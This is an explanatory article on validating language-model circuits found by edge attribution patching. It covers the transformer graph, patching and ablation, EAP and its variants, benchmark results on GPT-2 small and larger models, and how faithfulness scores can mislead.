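# Validating small circuits found by edge attribution in language models

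## What is a circuit in a language model, and how can one be spurious?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs by examining their internals. One of its main objects of study is the circuit, a small part of a network that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right person's name or choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. Researchers who report a circuit claim that this small part produces the behaviour and that the rest of the model hardly matters for it.

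A circuit can be defined by sufficiency or, more strongly, by actual use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the search for circuits behind a whole task as a search for minimal sets of components that suffice to reproduce a behaviour. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents software for finding and testing circuits, defines a circuit as "the small mechanism the model actually uses". Sufficiency is fairly easy to check by disabling everything else and seeing whether the behaviour survives, but it is much harder to establish that the model actually uses the circuit. A circuit is spurious if it suffices on the test but is not how the model produces the behaviour, and its score may not reveal this.

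### The model as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that might come next. Each input token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers study more than any other, has twelve layers. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which move information between token positions. For example, a head can move information from a name to a word ten words later. Each layer also has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately.

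All of these components communicate through the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a channel that does no processing of its own. A component reads the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. At any depth, then, the stream is a sum:

stream = token embeddings + outputs of all earlier heads + outputs of all earlier MLPs

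(A rescaling step before each component makes the real sum slightly less tidy, and researchers mostly fold that step into the neighbouring weights.)

This is why researchers can draw the model as a graph in which every node has an edge to every later node. The nodes are the heads and the MLPs, together with the input and the output. When a head in layer 9 reads the residual stream, the output of a head in layer 2 is still there as a separate term of the sum, without having passed through the layers in between. An edge is one node's term as a particular later node receives it. Edges have no weights of their own and do not appear in the model's code. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that this graph is mathematically equivalent to the usual drawing of the model. The graph also allows researchers to interfere with one connection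 while leaving the others alone.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in the graph for GPT-2 small, which has only 144 heads and 12 MLPs. The number is so high because each earlier node has three edges into an attention head, one for each way the head uses its input: as a query (what the head looks for from this position), as a key (what it compares with the query at each position) and as a value (what it passes along after a match). There are 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so there are no edges between them.

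The number of edges also depends on how finely we divide the model. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses a graph with a separate copy of every node at every token position, which gives GPT-2 small about 593,000 edges on average for one set of single-sentence prompts. In the coarser graph, where each node covers all positions, a circuit of 200 edges contains about 0.6% of the edges.

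### A task and its prompts

A researcher looking for a circuit first chooses a narrow task, rather than something as broad as English. The task consists of clean prompts, corrupted prompts to compare them with, and a metric.

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. A typical clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and items. A simple rule solves all of them: collect the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

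A corrupted prompt keeps the sentence but changes the detail that decides the answer. Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally", so that no name repeats and "Mary" and "John" are about equally likely to come next. Wang and colleagues put three unrelated names into the template, producing what the literature calls ABC prompts. In both cases the grammar stays the same and the next word should still be a name, so the differences inside the model between the original and corrupted runs have to do with the names.

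The choice of corrupted prompt determines which parts of the model are isolated. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Comparing this prompt with "The Louvre is in" isolates the parts of the model that process the landmark. Comparing it with its Italian translation isolates the parts that process the language of the text, and may entirely miss those that recall the fact.

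The usual metric for IOI is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score the model computes for a token before converting scores into probabilities, and the logit difference here is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". A positive value means that the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small across 100,000 prompts. On a single prompt, a difference of that size would make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". On the "Sally" version, the difference should be near zero.

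The logit difference has two advantages over the probability of "Mary". Some parts of the model only detect that a name should come next, and they raise the logits of both names equally, so their effect cancels in the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda also note that components add their outputs to the residual stream, so each adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference, whereas the same contribution can change a probability a lot or hardly at all depending on its starting value.

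### Patching an edge

A researcher tests whether an edge matters, such as one from head A in layer 7 to head B in layer 9, by changing what it carries.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt ("Sally gave a bottle of milk to") and save A's output.
2. Start a second run, on the clean prompt.
3. When the computation reaches B, take A's current output out of the sum that B reads and put the saved output in its place. All other nodes still receive A's current output.
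4. Let the run finish and compare the logit difference with that of an undisturbed clean run.

If the difference drops, the edge carries information that helps the model favour "Mary". Patching a whole node is less precise, because the replaced output reaches every later node.

Testing a circuit uses the same operation on a larger scale. The researcher patches every edge in the complement, which is everything outside the circuit, and leaves the circuit's own edges alone. Hanna and colleagues write the input to each node as a sum over its incoming edges:

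input = Σ [ i · z + (1 − i) · z′ ]

Here i is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not, z is the sending node's output in the current run, and z′ is that node's output on the corrupted prompt. Setting every i to 1 gives an ordinary clean run, and setting every i to 0 is equivalent to running the model on the corrupted prompt. When only some edges are in the circuit, information specific to the clean prompt can travel only along those edges. The value of z can differ from the node's output in an ordinary clean run, since the sending node may itself have received partly corrupted input.

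Patching is a form of ablation, which means replacing an activation (any number or vector inside the model) to remove the information in it. Patching from another prompt is also called resample ablation. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros. This is simple but crude, because zero has no special meaning inside the model. Later components may rely on an earlier component's typical output as a constant offset, and zeroing removes that offset too. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over many prompts, which keeps what the prompts have in common and removes what varies between them.

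The average output of a head that copies names still indicates that a name comes next, but not which one. Wang and colleagues averaged over ABC prompts because a name always repeats in the IOI prompts, so an average over those would have preserved the information about repetition that the ablation was supposed to remove. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the components that make the model predict a name at all, and mean ablation for those who take it as given that the model will predict a name.

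Patching 32,491 edges one at a time is slow, and larger models have far more edges. Edge attribution takes much less computation because it uses gradients to estimate the effect of every patch at once.

### Three criteria, and why small is attractive

Wang and colleagues proposed judging a circuit by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model does, complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it has no parts that are irrelevant to the task.

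Automated methods mostly aim at faithfulness because it is easier to test than completeness. A faithfulness test needs one ablated run per prompt, while a thorough completeness test would have to check every subset of the circuit, and the number of subsets doubles with each part added.

If faithfulness and completeness were the only criteria, the whole model would be the ideal circuit, because it reproduces itself perfectly and leaves nothing out, but it would explain nothing. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow in which the subgraph is an intermediate product. Researchers then manually form and test hypotheses about what each node does. This is feasible with 200 edges. A person can draw the circuit, patch each edge in turn, look at what every head attends to, and even test all 19,900 pairs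 of edges for interactions, whereas the full graph of GPT-2 small has some 528 million pairs.

The IOI circuit is an example of the kind of explanation researchers hope to end up with. Wang and colleagues sorted its 26 attention heads into seven classes by function. Some heads detect that a name has occurred before. Others reduce the attention that later heads pay to the repeated name, and "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output. Assigning a role to each part goes well beyond listing high-scoring edges, and the roles can be wrong even when the list is right.

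### Five ways to score well and still mislead

A circuit can score well by chance. There are more than 10^500 ways to choose 200 edges out of 32,491, and any procedure that tries many candidates and keeps the best will select partly for luck, which inflates the winner's score. Similarly, if a thousand people each call ten coin flips, more likely than not at least one of them will get all ten right. A circuit that scored best among thousands on the same fifty sentences deserves similar caution until it has done well on new ones. Even without a search, a circuit can score well by chance if the task is so easy to preserve that almost any 200 edges would do. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) therefore proposes comparing a circuit with randomly drawn circuits of the same size.

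Which edges a circuit contains may also depend on the intervention used to find them. Miller and colleagues discuss a toy transformer whose weights come from a known program instead of training, so what each part does is clear. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an "x". It uses one edge only for the position of each token. Zero ablation removes this information and breaks the calculation, so the edge looks essential. Patching from a corrupted prompt has no effect, because that prompt's tokens are in the same positions. Miller and colleagues call neither result wrong. In their view, the ablation helps define the task, which includes working out positions under zero ablation but not under patching. On that view, it is a mistake to report the edges as a fact about the model without stating which ablation was used.

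The choice of prompts can cause the same kind of problem. In the standard IOI sentences, only the subject's name repeats, so "find the person who receives the milk" and "find the name that occurs once" always have the same answer. Wang and colleagues wrote passages in which the second rule fails. In one of them, John and Mary go to the store, the next sentence mentions that Mary had a good day, and the passage ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The answer is still "Mary", but now both names occur twice. A circuit that detects the repeated name may be a good account of the model's behavior on the original templates. But those templates can't justify calling it the model's circuit for identifying indirect objects, because no score on them can distinguish between the two rules.

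A circuit can be real without being the only one that performs the task. Suppose, as Wang and colleagues do, that a model contains two identical circuits with no parts in common, and that it gets the answer right if either of them works. A researcher who finds one can ablate everything else, including the other circuit, and see no loss. A second researcher who finds the other circuit will get the same result. Both report a faithful circuit, but the two circuits share no edges, and each describes only half of what the model does. Training probably doesn't produce exact duplicates, and Wang and colleagues agree, but they expect redundancy to be more common when one examines only a narrow slice of what a model learned. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines circuit non-uniqueness more generally as the case where two different circuits both reproduce a model's performance on a task within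 a set tolerance, and calls it strong if the two have little overlap. Each circuit in the example is also incomplete, and non-uniqueness and incompleteness often occur together. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that where components are redundant, a compact set can account for the entire measured effect and still miss contributors.

Finally, a circuit may contain the right nodes and edges but be explained wrongly. Wang and colleagues found induction heads in the IOI circuit. These attention heads usually continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, they raise the score of B. In the sentence about Mary and John, an induction head at the second "John" would usually promote "went", the word that followed the first "John". According to Wang and colleagues, later heads instead use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the position of the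 first "John", and so steer attention away from it. (They did not work out how the pointer operates.) A researcher who assumed that the induction heads were playing their usual role would therefore misexplain a correct circuit. A faithfulness test cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because it runs the same edges in either case. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that showing a set of paths is enough to preserve a behaviour does not confirm which information travels along each path. To confirm that, a researcher also has to patch the connections within the circuit, using prompts that change one piece of information at a time.

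## How does edge attribution pick out a few edges?

An automated search for a circuit first scores every edge and then uses the scores to select a set of edges. The methods differ mostly in how they score edges, because the obvious way takes too much compute.

### Exact patching and ACDC

The obvious score for an edge is the change in the metric when a researcher patches only that edge. Each measurement takes one forward pass, meaning one run of the model from input to output. Scoring all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts would take about 32 million forward passes. In a larger model, each pass also takes more compute.

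ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), by Conmy and colleagues, automates this procedure but deletes edges as it goes. It works backwards through the graph from the output. At each node, it patches the incoming edges one at a time and permanently deletes an edge if the patch changes the metric by less than a threshold τ. Raising τ makes the final circuit smaller. Because ACDC tests each edge with the earlier deletions in place, it can detect an edge that became important when another was deleted.

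This still takes up to one forward pass per edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, say the number of passes grows exponentially with the number of nodes. That looks like an overstatement, since the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Even so, they ran repeated exact patching only on a very small model, because it already took too much compute on GPT-2 small.

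### One gradient for all edges

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of each patch instead of measuring it. Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching, and Syed and colleagues turned it into a method for finding circuits.

Take an edge from node u to node v. On the clean prompt it carries the vector z, the output of u, and on the corrupted prompt it would carry z′. Call the metric M. A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

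M(patched) ≈ M(clean) + (z′ − z) · ∂M/∂z

where the derivative covers only the route through this one edge. It is a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the rate at which M changes as each entry of the vector changes. The edge's vector is one term in the sum that v reads, so adding a little to that term has the same effect as adding it to the whole sum. The gradient for the edge therefore equals the gradient at the input of v, whichever node the edge comes from:

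score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · ∇ᵥM

The method takes little compute. A forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives z′ for every node, and one on the clean prompt gives z. One backward pass, the same computation used in training, then gives the gradient at every input. GPT-2 small has 157 nodes that send output and 445 separate inputs, counting three for each head. Multiplying the pair of vectors for each edge gives all 32,491 scores, which the researcher then averages over the prompts.

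A Taylor expansion is meant for small changes, but swapping in another prompt's activations is not a small change. Syed and colleagues checked the estimates on a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions. EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in the exact scores and overstated the effects about twofold. Yet on two of three tasks, EAP matched circuits worked out by hand better than ACDC did, probably because selecting a circuit only requires the important edges to rank near the top, so errors further down do no harm.

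A match with a human-found circuit is weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit can have nearly all the right nodes and still lack an edge it needs to work. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the human IOI circuit had a faithfulness of zero. The corresponding circuit for another task, Greater-Than, reached 51%.

### When the gradient is zero

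EAP uses the slope of the metric at the clean prompt, which can be a poor predictor of how the metric behaves further away. Suppose the metric is min(z, 1), where z is a single number that an edge carries. The metric rises with z until z reaches 1, then stays flat. Let z be 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

- Exact patching takes the metric from min(2, 1) = 1 to min(0, 1) = 0, a change of −1.
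- EAP multiplies the change in z, which is −2, by the slope at z = 2, which is 0. Its score is 0.

The edge accounts for the entire metric, but EAP scores it as irrelevant. Something similar can happen in a real model when an attention head already gives almost all of its attention to one token. A small change to the signal hardly affects the attention, but removing the signal would redirect it.

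EAP can also overestimate an edge's effect. If z is 0 on the clean prompt and 2 on the corrupted one, exact patching changes the metric by +1, but EAP estimates +2 because it extrapolates from the slope at z = 0. Syed and colleagues found that, for the edges whose effects EAP overstated most, the metric flattened out as they gradually moved the edge from its clean to its corrupted value.

Hanna and colleagues addressed the problem with EAP-IG, which borrows integrated gradients, an older technique for working out which parts of an input matter. Instead of one gradient at the clean prompt, EAP-IG averages gradients at m points on the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one:

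score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥM( x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) ),  k = 1, …, m

Here x and x′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the vectors that enter the first layer. In the example, z fills both roles, so five steps put the points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so the average slope is 0.4. Multiplying by −2 gives −0.8, close to the true value of −1. Fifteen steps would give −0.93.

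In a real model, EAP-IG blends whole prompts, so every activation changes at once. This is why m passes are enough to score all the edges. Exact patching changes one edge and leaves the rest of the model running on the clean prompt. EAP-IG therefore averages gradients from states that no single-edge patch would produce, and we shouldn't expect it to be simply a more accurate version of EAP. Hanna and colleagues found that its errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's. Its scores did correlate better with the exact ones (above 0.8 on all six of their tasks), and among roughly the top 50 edges its ranking agreed better with exact patching.

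EAP-IG also works with metrics that EAP cannot use, such as the KL divergence, which Conmy and colleagues recommend. This divergence measures how far the patched model's predictions have moved from the normal model's. At the clean prompt the two sets of predictions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and the gradient is zero for every edge. EAP-IG can still use this metric because the gradient is not zero at the blended prompts.

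Hanna and colleagues chose five steps, which makes EAP-IG about five times as slow as EAP. Three steps worked nearly as well, but two failed on Greater-Than. A simpler rule, which averages the gradients at only the clean and corrupted prompts, matched EAP-IG on five of the six tasks. A variant by Marks and colleagues blends node outputs, one layer at a time, instead of input embeddings. It worked about as well but is slower, because its running time grows with the number of layers as well as the number of steps.

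### From scores to a circuit

In most papers, edges that help the behaviour get positive scores and edges that work against it get negative ones. In the IOI circuit, for example, some heads lower the logit of the correct name. A researcher who ranks edges by signed score leaves out the edges with negative scores and gets a circuit that performs better, possibly better than the model itself. Hanna and colleagues ranked edges by absolute score because they wanted the circuit to include everything with a large influence on the behaviour.

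The simplest selection rule, which Syed and colleagues used, keeps the n edges with the highest absolute scores. It tends to keep some edges that have no effect, because they lead into a node with no selected outgoing edges or out of a node with no selected incoming ones. A node without incoming edges receives only corrupted input, so its output is the same as if it were outside the circuit. Researchers therefore prune both kinds of node along with their edges, and repeat the pruning because each removal can leave another node without incoming or outgoing edges.

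Hanna and colleagues reduced the waste with a greedy search:

1. Start with the output node alone.
2. Among the unused edges that lead into a node already in the circuit, add the one with the highest absolute score.
3. Add the node that edge comes from, if it is new.
4. Repeat until the circuit has n edges.

Every node in the result has a path to the output, but some may have no path from the input, so pruning is still necessary. Pruning can leave fewer than n edges, so n is only a maximum. On one task, 1,000 edges chosen by EAP scores were pruned to 807, and 1,000 chosen by EAP-IG scores were pruned to 916.

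### Six tasks on GPT-2 small

In the 2024 comparison that established EAP-IG, Hanna and colleagues scored all the edges of GPT-2 small with EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching, then built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges (up to 2,000 where those fell short). They aimed for a circuit with 1–2% of the edges, or about 325 to 650, that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model on corrupted prompts.

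| Task | Example prompt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "… John gave a bottle of milk to" | EAP and EAP-IG level off near 0.6, exact patching soon passes 0.8 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" | Exact patching leads up to 500 edges, but all three pass 0.8 |
| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | EAP-IG beats EAP by about 0.1 at small sizes |
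| Capital and country | "Tirana, the capital of" | EAP-IG beats EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | EAP's circuits fail completely until 1,000 edges |
| Hypernymy (naming a category) | "diamonds, and other" | At 2,000 edges EAP-IG with KL divergence is fully faithful, EAP only about half |

EAP failed on subject–verb agreement largely because of one edge, from the input embeddings to the MLP in the first layer, which the other methods scored highly and EAP did not. Many of the heads that EAP selected also had no incoming edges in the circuit, which made their outgoing edges useless, and at budgets of 100 and 200 edges pruning removed everything.

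The IOI result for EAP-IG is more concerning because circuit researchers know this task best. EAP-IG lagged behind exact patching there when it used the logit difference, but not when it used KL divergence. On hypernymy, EAP-IG with KL divergence was more faithful than either version of exact patching. Hanna and colleagues cautioned that the circuit may have scored so well because it missed important heads that work against the behaviour.

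The 85% target also keeps the circuits much smaller than a stricter target would. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained GPT-2 small on a further billion tokens of ordinary web text and then ran EAP-IG on IOI. The smallest tested circuit to reach 85% faithfulness had 1,000 edges. Reaching 90% took 4,000 edges, and 95% took 16,000, about half of the graph. A second copy, trained to withstand small hostile changes to its token embeddings, needed only 1,000 and 2,000 edges for the same two targets. Raising the target from 85% to 95% can therefore require many times more edges, and how many depends on the model's training as well as the task.

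### EAP-IG on a common benchmark

Six tasks on one small model from 2019 are a narrow basis for comparing methods. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared them on four models of up to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard sets of school science questions.

MIB scores a method across circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. Plotting faithfulness against size gives a curve. One of the two scores, the circuit-model distance (CMD), is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1, so lower is better. The other, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under the curve, so higher is better, and it rewards circuits that outperform the model. A selection of the CMD results:

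| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | Llama-3.1 8B, arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B, hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Node attribution with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

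Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs performs best on average on both scores. Its lead is clearer on CPR. For IOI, it scored 1.85 against EAP's 1.20 on GPT-2 small, and 1.63 against 0.26 on Qwen. Scoring whole nodes did much worse, probably because including a node counts all of its outgoing edges toward the circuit's size. Methods that train a mask over the edges came close to EAP-IG but needed far more memory.

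Exact patching beat every approximation for IOI on GPT-2 small but did surprisingly badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on a small model trained to contain a known circuit. They measured how reliably each method ranks a true edge above a false one, on a scale where 1 is perfect. EAP scored 0.73. EAP-IG scored 0.71, or 0.81 with blended activations. Exact patching scored 0.28, lower than the 0.44 for random scores. This may be because exact patching is so slow that it was run on fewer prompts. Mueller and colleagues also point out that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many together. If that is the main reason, even a perfect estimate of single-edge effects would not guarantee a good circuit.

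The ranking is a weak guide to very small circuits. MIB measures area along an axis that runs from no edges to all of them, and circuits with up to 2% of the edges cover only a fiftieth of that axis. A method whose circuits recovered nothing below 2% would add only about 0.02 to its CMD. The same arithmetic applies to the random baseline, where circuits that recover nothing at any tested size up to 50%, and everything at 100%, score 0.75. The near-perfect values in the table therefore mostly reflect circuits with thousands of edges, and they are compatible with the poor results Hanna and colleagues found for IOI at a few hundred edges.

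Teams have since improved on these baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which three teams submitted eight methods to MIB. One of the strongest averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a trained mask. For IOI on GPT-2 small, its CPR was 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG, and both had a CMD of 0.03.

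### Repairing the estimate

Relevance patching (RelP; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps EAP's three passes but changes the backward one. It replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that distributes a network's output over the components that contributed to it. In practice, the backward pass treats some quantities as constants, including the attention weights, the scale factor in each normalisation step and part of each activation function.

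Applied to min(z, 1), the same idea would write the metric as z times a factor. At z = 2 the factor is 0.5. Holding it fixed gives a score of −2 × 0.5 = −1, which is exactly right. (It is right because the corrupted value happens to be zero. With a corrupted value of 1, the true change would be 0 and the estimate −0.5.)

RelP can be much more accurate than ordinary attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used both to estimate the effect of patching MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large on 100 IOI prompts. Attribution patching's estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the exact effects, while RelP's had a correlation of 0.956. Improvements for attention outputs were smaller. These tests concern whole components, not edges, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP also works well when it replaces the gradients in MIB's edge methods.

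Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead work out how large the error is. They carry the Taylor expansion one term further. With δ for the change in an activation and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, the exact effect is

Δ = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Attribution patching uses only the first term of a Taylor expansion. The second term describes how the slope changes as the activation changes, and Zhang and Wang find that it accounts for most of the error. The second term depends on everything downstream of the patched component. Curvature in the component's own activation function barely predicts it (the correlation was 0.04), and correcting for that local curvature made the estimates far worse than leaving them uncorrected.

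Dividing the size of the second term by the size of the first gives a reliability score for each estimate. In a test on Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, which helps detect the repeated name in IOI, ranks 7th among the model's 144 heads, with an exact effect of 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, low enough to be left out of a small circuit. The head's reliability score was 1.32, a clear sign that the estimate could be wrong. Adding the second-order term raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

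Where the change in activation is large, a single correction can overshoot. On IOI in Pythia-410M it raised the average error for the five most important heads from 22% to 47%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps brought it down to 18%. The five-step version also cut the error in Llama-3.1 8B from 20% to 3.5%. (On min(z, 1) one correction at z = 2 would achieve nothing, because the curve is flat there and the second derivative is zero as well.)

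Zhang and Wang also applied the correction to edges on MIB. The five-step version beat both EAP and EAP-IG on CPR and CMD in five of six settings. For IOI on GPT-2 small, for instance, CMD fell from EAP-IG's 0.032 to 0.025. The extra compute is a serious drawback, however. EAP scores all edges with one backward pass, whereas isolating the second-order term for a particular edge takes an additional backward pass for that edge alone. Patching the edge would measure its effect exactly with a single forward pass, which takes no more compute, so there seems to be little reason to correct a suspicious estimate instead. The reliability analysis may therefore be more useful for explaining EAP's errors than for repairing them.

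It is also unclear how much a more accurate estimate improves the circuit. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) presents GIM, another modified backward pass for EAP, designed to account for interactions between components. Zhang and Wang found it less accurate than plain attribution patching for individual heads on 12 of 13 tasks, but they note that GIM has a different goal, which is to find faithful circuits of edges. EAP-IG had already shown that a method can find more faithful circuits without consistently reducing the error of its estimates.

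### Scoring each position separately

All the edge scores so far are combined across the token positions in a prompt. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another therefore gets a combined score of zero. An edge with small effects everywhere can also outrank one that is crucial at a single position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* measures both problems for IOI on GPT-2 small. Preventing the cancellation changed 17% of the edges in the top 1%, compared with 4% when only the prompts changed. Correcting the second problem gave almost identical figures.

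The remedy is to compute a separate EAP score at each position. This requires a new kind of edge, because attention heads move information between positions. To score the link from an earlier word to a head, the method recalculates the head's output with only that word's key or value vector taken from the corrupted prompt. It then multiplies the change in output by the gradient at that output. The recalculation goes through the attention weights exactly, so the linear approximation applies only to the rest of the model.

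Prompts of different lengths need an extra step, since the fifth token may be a verb in one and part of a name in another. The researchers label spans of text by their role, so that "war" and "Black Plague" each count as one subject position. A language model can define and apply these labels about as well as people can, judging by the faithfulness of the resulting circuits.

On the Greater-Than task, position-aware circuits were as faithful as ordinary circuits with orders of magnitude fewer edges. They need fewer because they can include an edge at only some positions, while an ordinary circuit must include it at every position or leave it out. A paper that reports a tiny circuit should therefore state whether its graph was position-aware.

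### Better selection from the same scores

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, left the EAP-IG scores alone and worked on the selection. They first computed the scores on ten resampled sets of prompts. For IOI on GPT-2 small, 9.1% of the edges with non-negligible scores came out positive in some samples and negative in others. Dropping edges with unstable scores is one of their three changes. (How far whole circuits vary with the prompts is a larger question.)

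Ranking by absolute score can fill a small circuit with edges that work against the behaviour. Their second change is therefore to reserve a fixed share of the budget for the edges with the highest positive scores and select the rest by absolute score. The best share differs between models and tasks, so they had to tune it each time. Their third change replaces greedy search with integer linear programming, an optimisation technique that looks for the best-scoring connected set of edges as a whole.

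The improvements were modest. On the public test sets, the combination chosen for each score beat greedy selection in four of six settings. For IOI on GPT-2 small, CMD improved from 0.0308 to 0.0294. The largest CPR gain was for IOI on Qwen, from 2.27 to 2.51. Both scores got worse for IOI on Gemma-2.

Other methods change what gets selected. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes a way to build a circuit of any required size from circuits already found at other sizes. It takes the largest one within that size and fills the remaining places with the top edges of the next larger one. Another entry in the shared task, which Arad and colleagues describe, scores complete paths from input to output. Its CMD for IOI was 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.57 on Qwen, not far from random.

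Nikankin and colleagues found that integer programming produced circuits with much higher total scores than greedy search did, but these circuits were hardly more faithful. They suspect that EAP-IG's scores are still too far from the true importance of the edges. The total score may also be the wrong thing to maximise, because adding up scores assumes that each edge contributes the same amount whatever else is in the circuit, but some edges matter only in combination with others.

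## How is faithfulness measured, and what does the score depend on?

A faithfulness score compares three runs of the same model: an ordinary run on the clean prompt, an ordinary run on the corrupted prompt, and a run on the clean prompt with every edge outside the circuit patched. The model computes the patched run node by node. Edges in the circuit carry the sending node's output from that run, and patched edges carry its saved output from the corrupted run.

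The faithfulness score depends on whether circuit edges carry values from the current run or from an ordinary clean run. Suppose a circuit includes the edge from head A to head B but no edges into A. In the current run, A receives only corrupted input, so its output carries no useful information. In an ordinary clean run, A's output would depend on every earlier node, so the score would include computation done outside the circuit.

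### From three runs to one number

Hanna and colleagues turn the three measurements into a score:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here b is the whole model's average metric on the clean prompts, b′ is its average on the corrupted prompts, and m is the circuit's average. If the metric is logit difference, with b = 3.5, b′ = 0.1 and m = 3.0, the score is (3.0 − 0.1) / (3.5 − 0.1), or about 0.85.

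The corrupted baseline hardly matters in this example, since 3.0 / 3.5 is 0.86. It matters much more when the corrupted prompt has a definite answer of its own. In the capital–country task, the corrupted prompt might replace "Tirana" with "Brasilia", and the metric is the logit of "Albania" minus that of "Brazil". If b is 3.5 and b′ is −3.5, a circuit that gives both countries the same logit scores 0.5. To score 0.85, it needs a logit difference of only 2.45, or 70% of the model's. The same 85% target is therefore easier to reach on some tasks than on others.

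Scores can also exceed 1 if the parts outside the circuit suppress the answer on balance, as *Sparse Transformer* (2026) notes. Hanna and Mueller (2024) report an extreme case in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, which studies how Pythia-70M reads ambiguous sentence openings such as "After the politician signed the bill". Their circuits were made of learned features instead of heads and MLPs. A circuit of 155 features for one kind of sentence scored 0.20, and a circuit of 65 features for another kind scored 3.48. They did not treat 3.48 as a success. The circuit probably lacked many features favouring the opposite reading. As they added features, the score moved unevenly towards 1, and it took many hundreds of features to get close.

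Their test also left all features of the embedding and the first layer intact, even those outside the circuit, because features this early in the model mostly detect individual words. The score of a 65-feature circuit therefore also depends on features outside it.

### Comparing whole predictions, or only answers

The logit difference involves only two tokens. KL divergence compares the predictions for every token in the vocabulary:

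KL = Σ p(t) · log [ p(t) / q(t) ]

where p(t) is the probability the model gives to token t and q(t) is the probability the circuit gives it.

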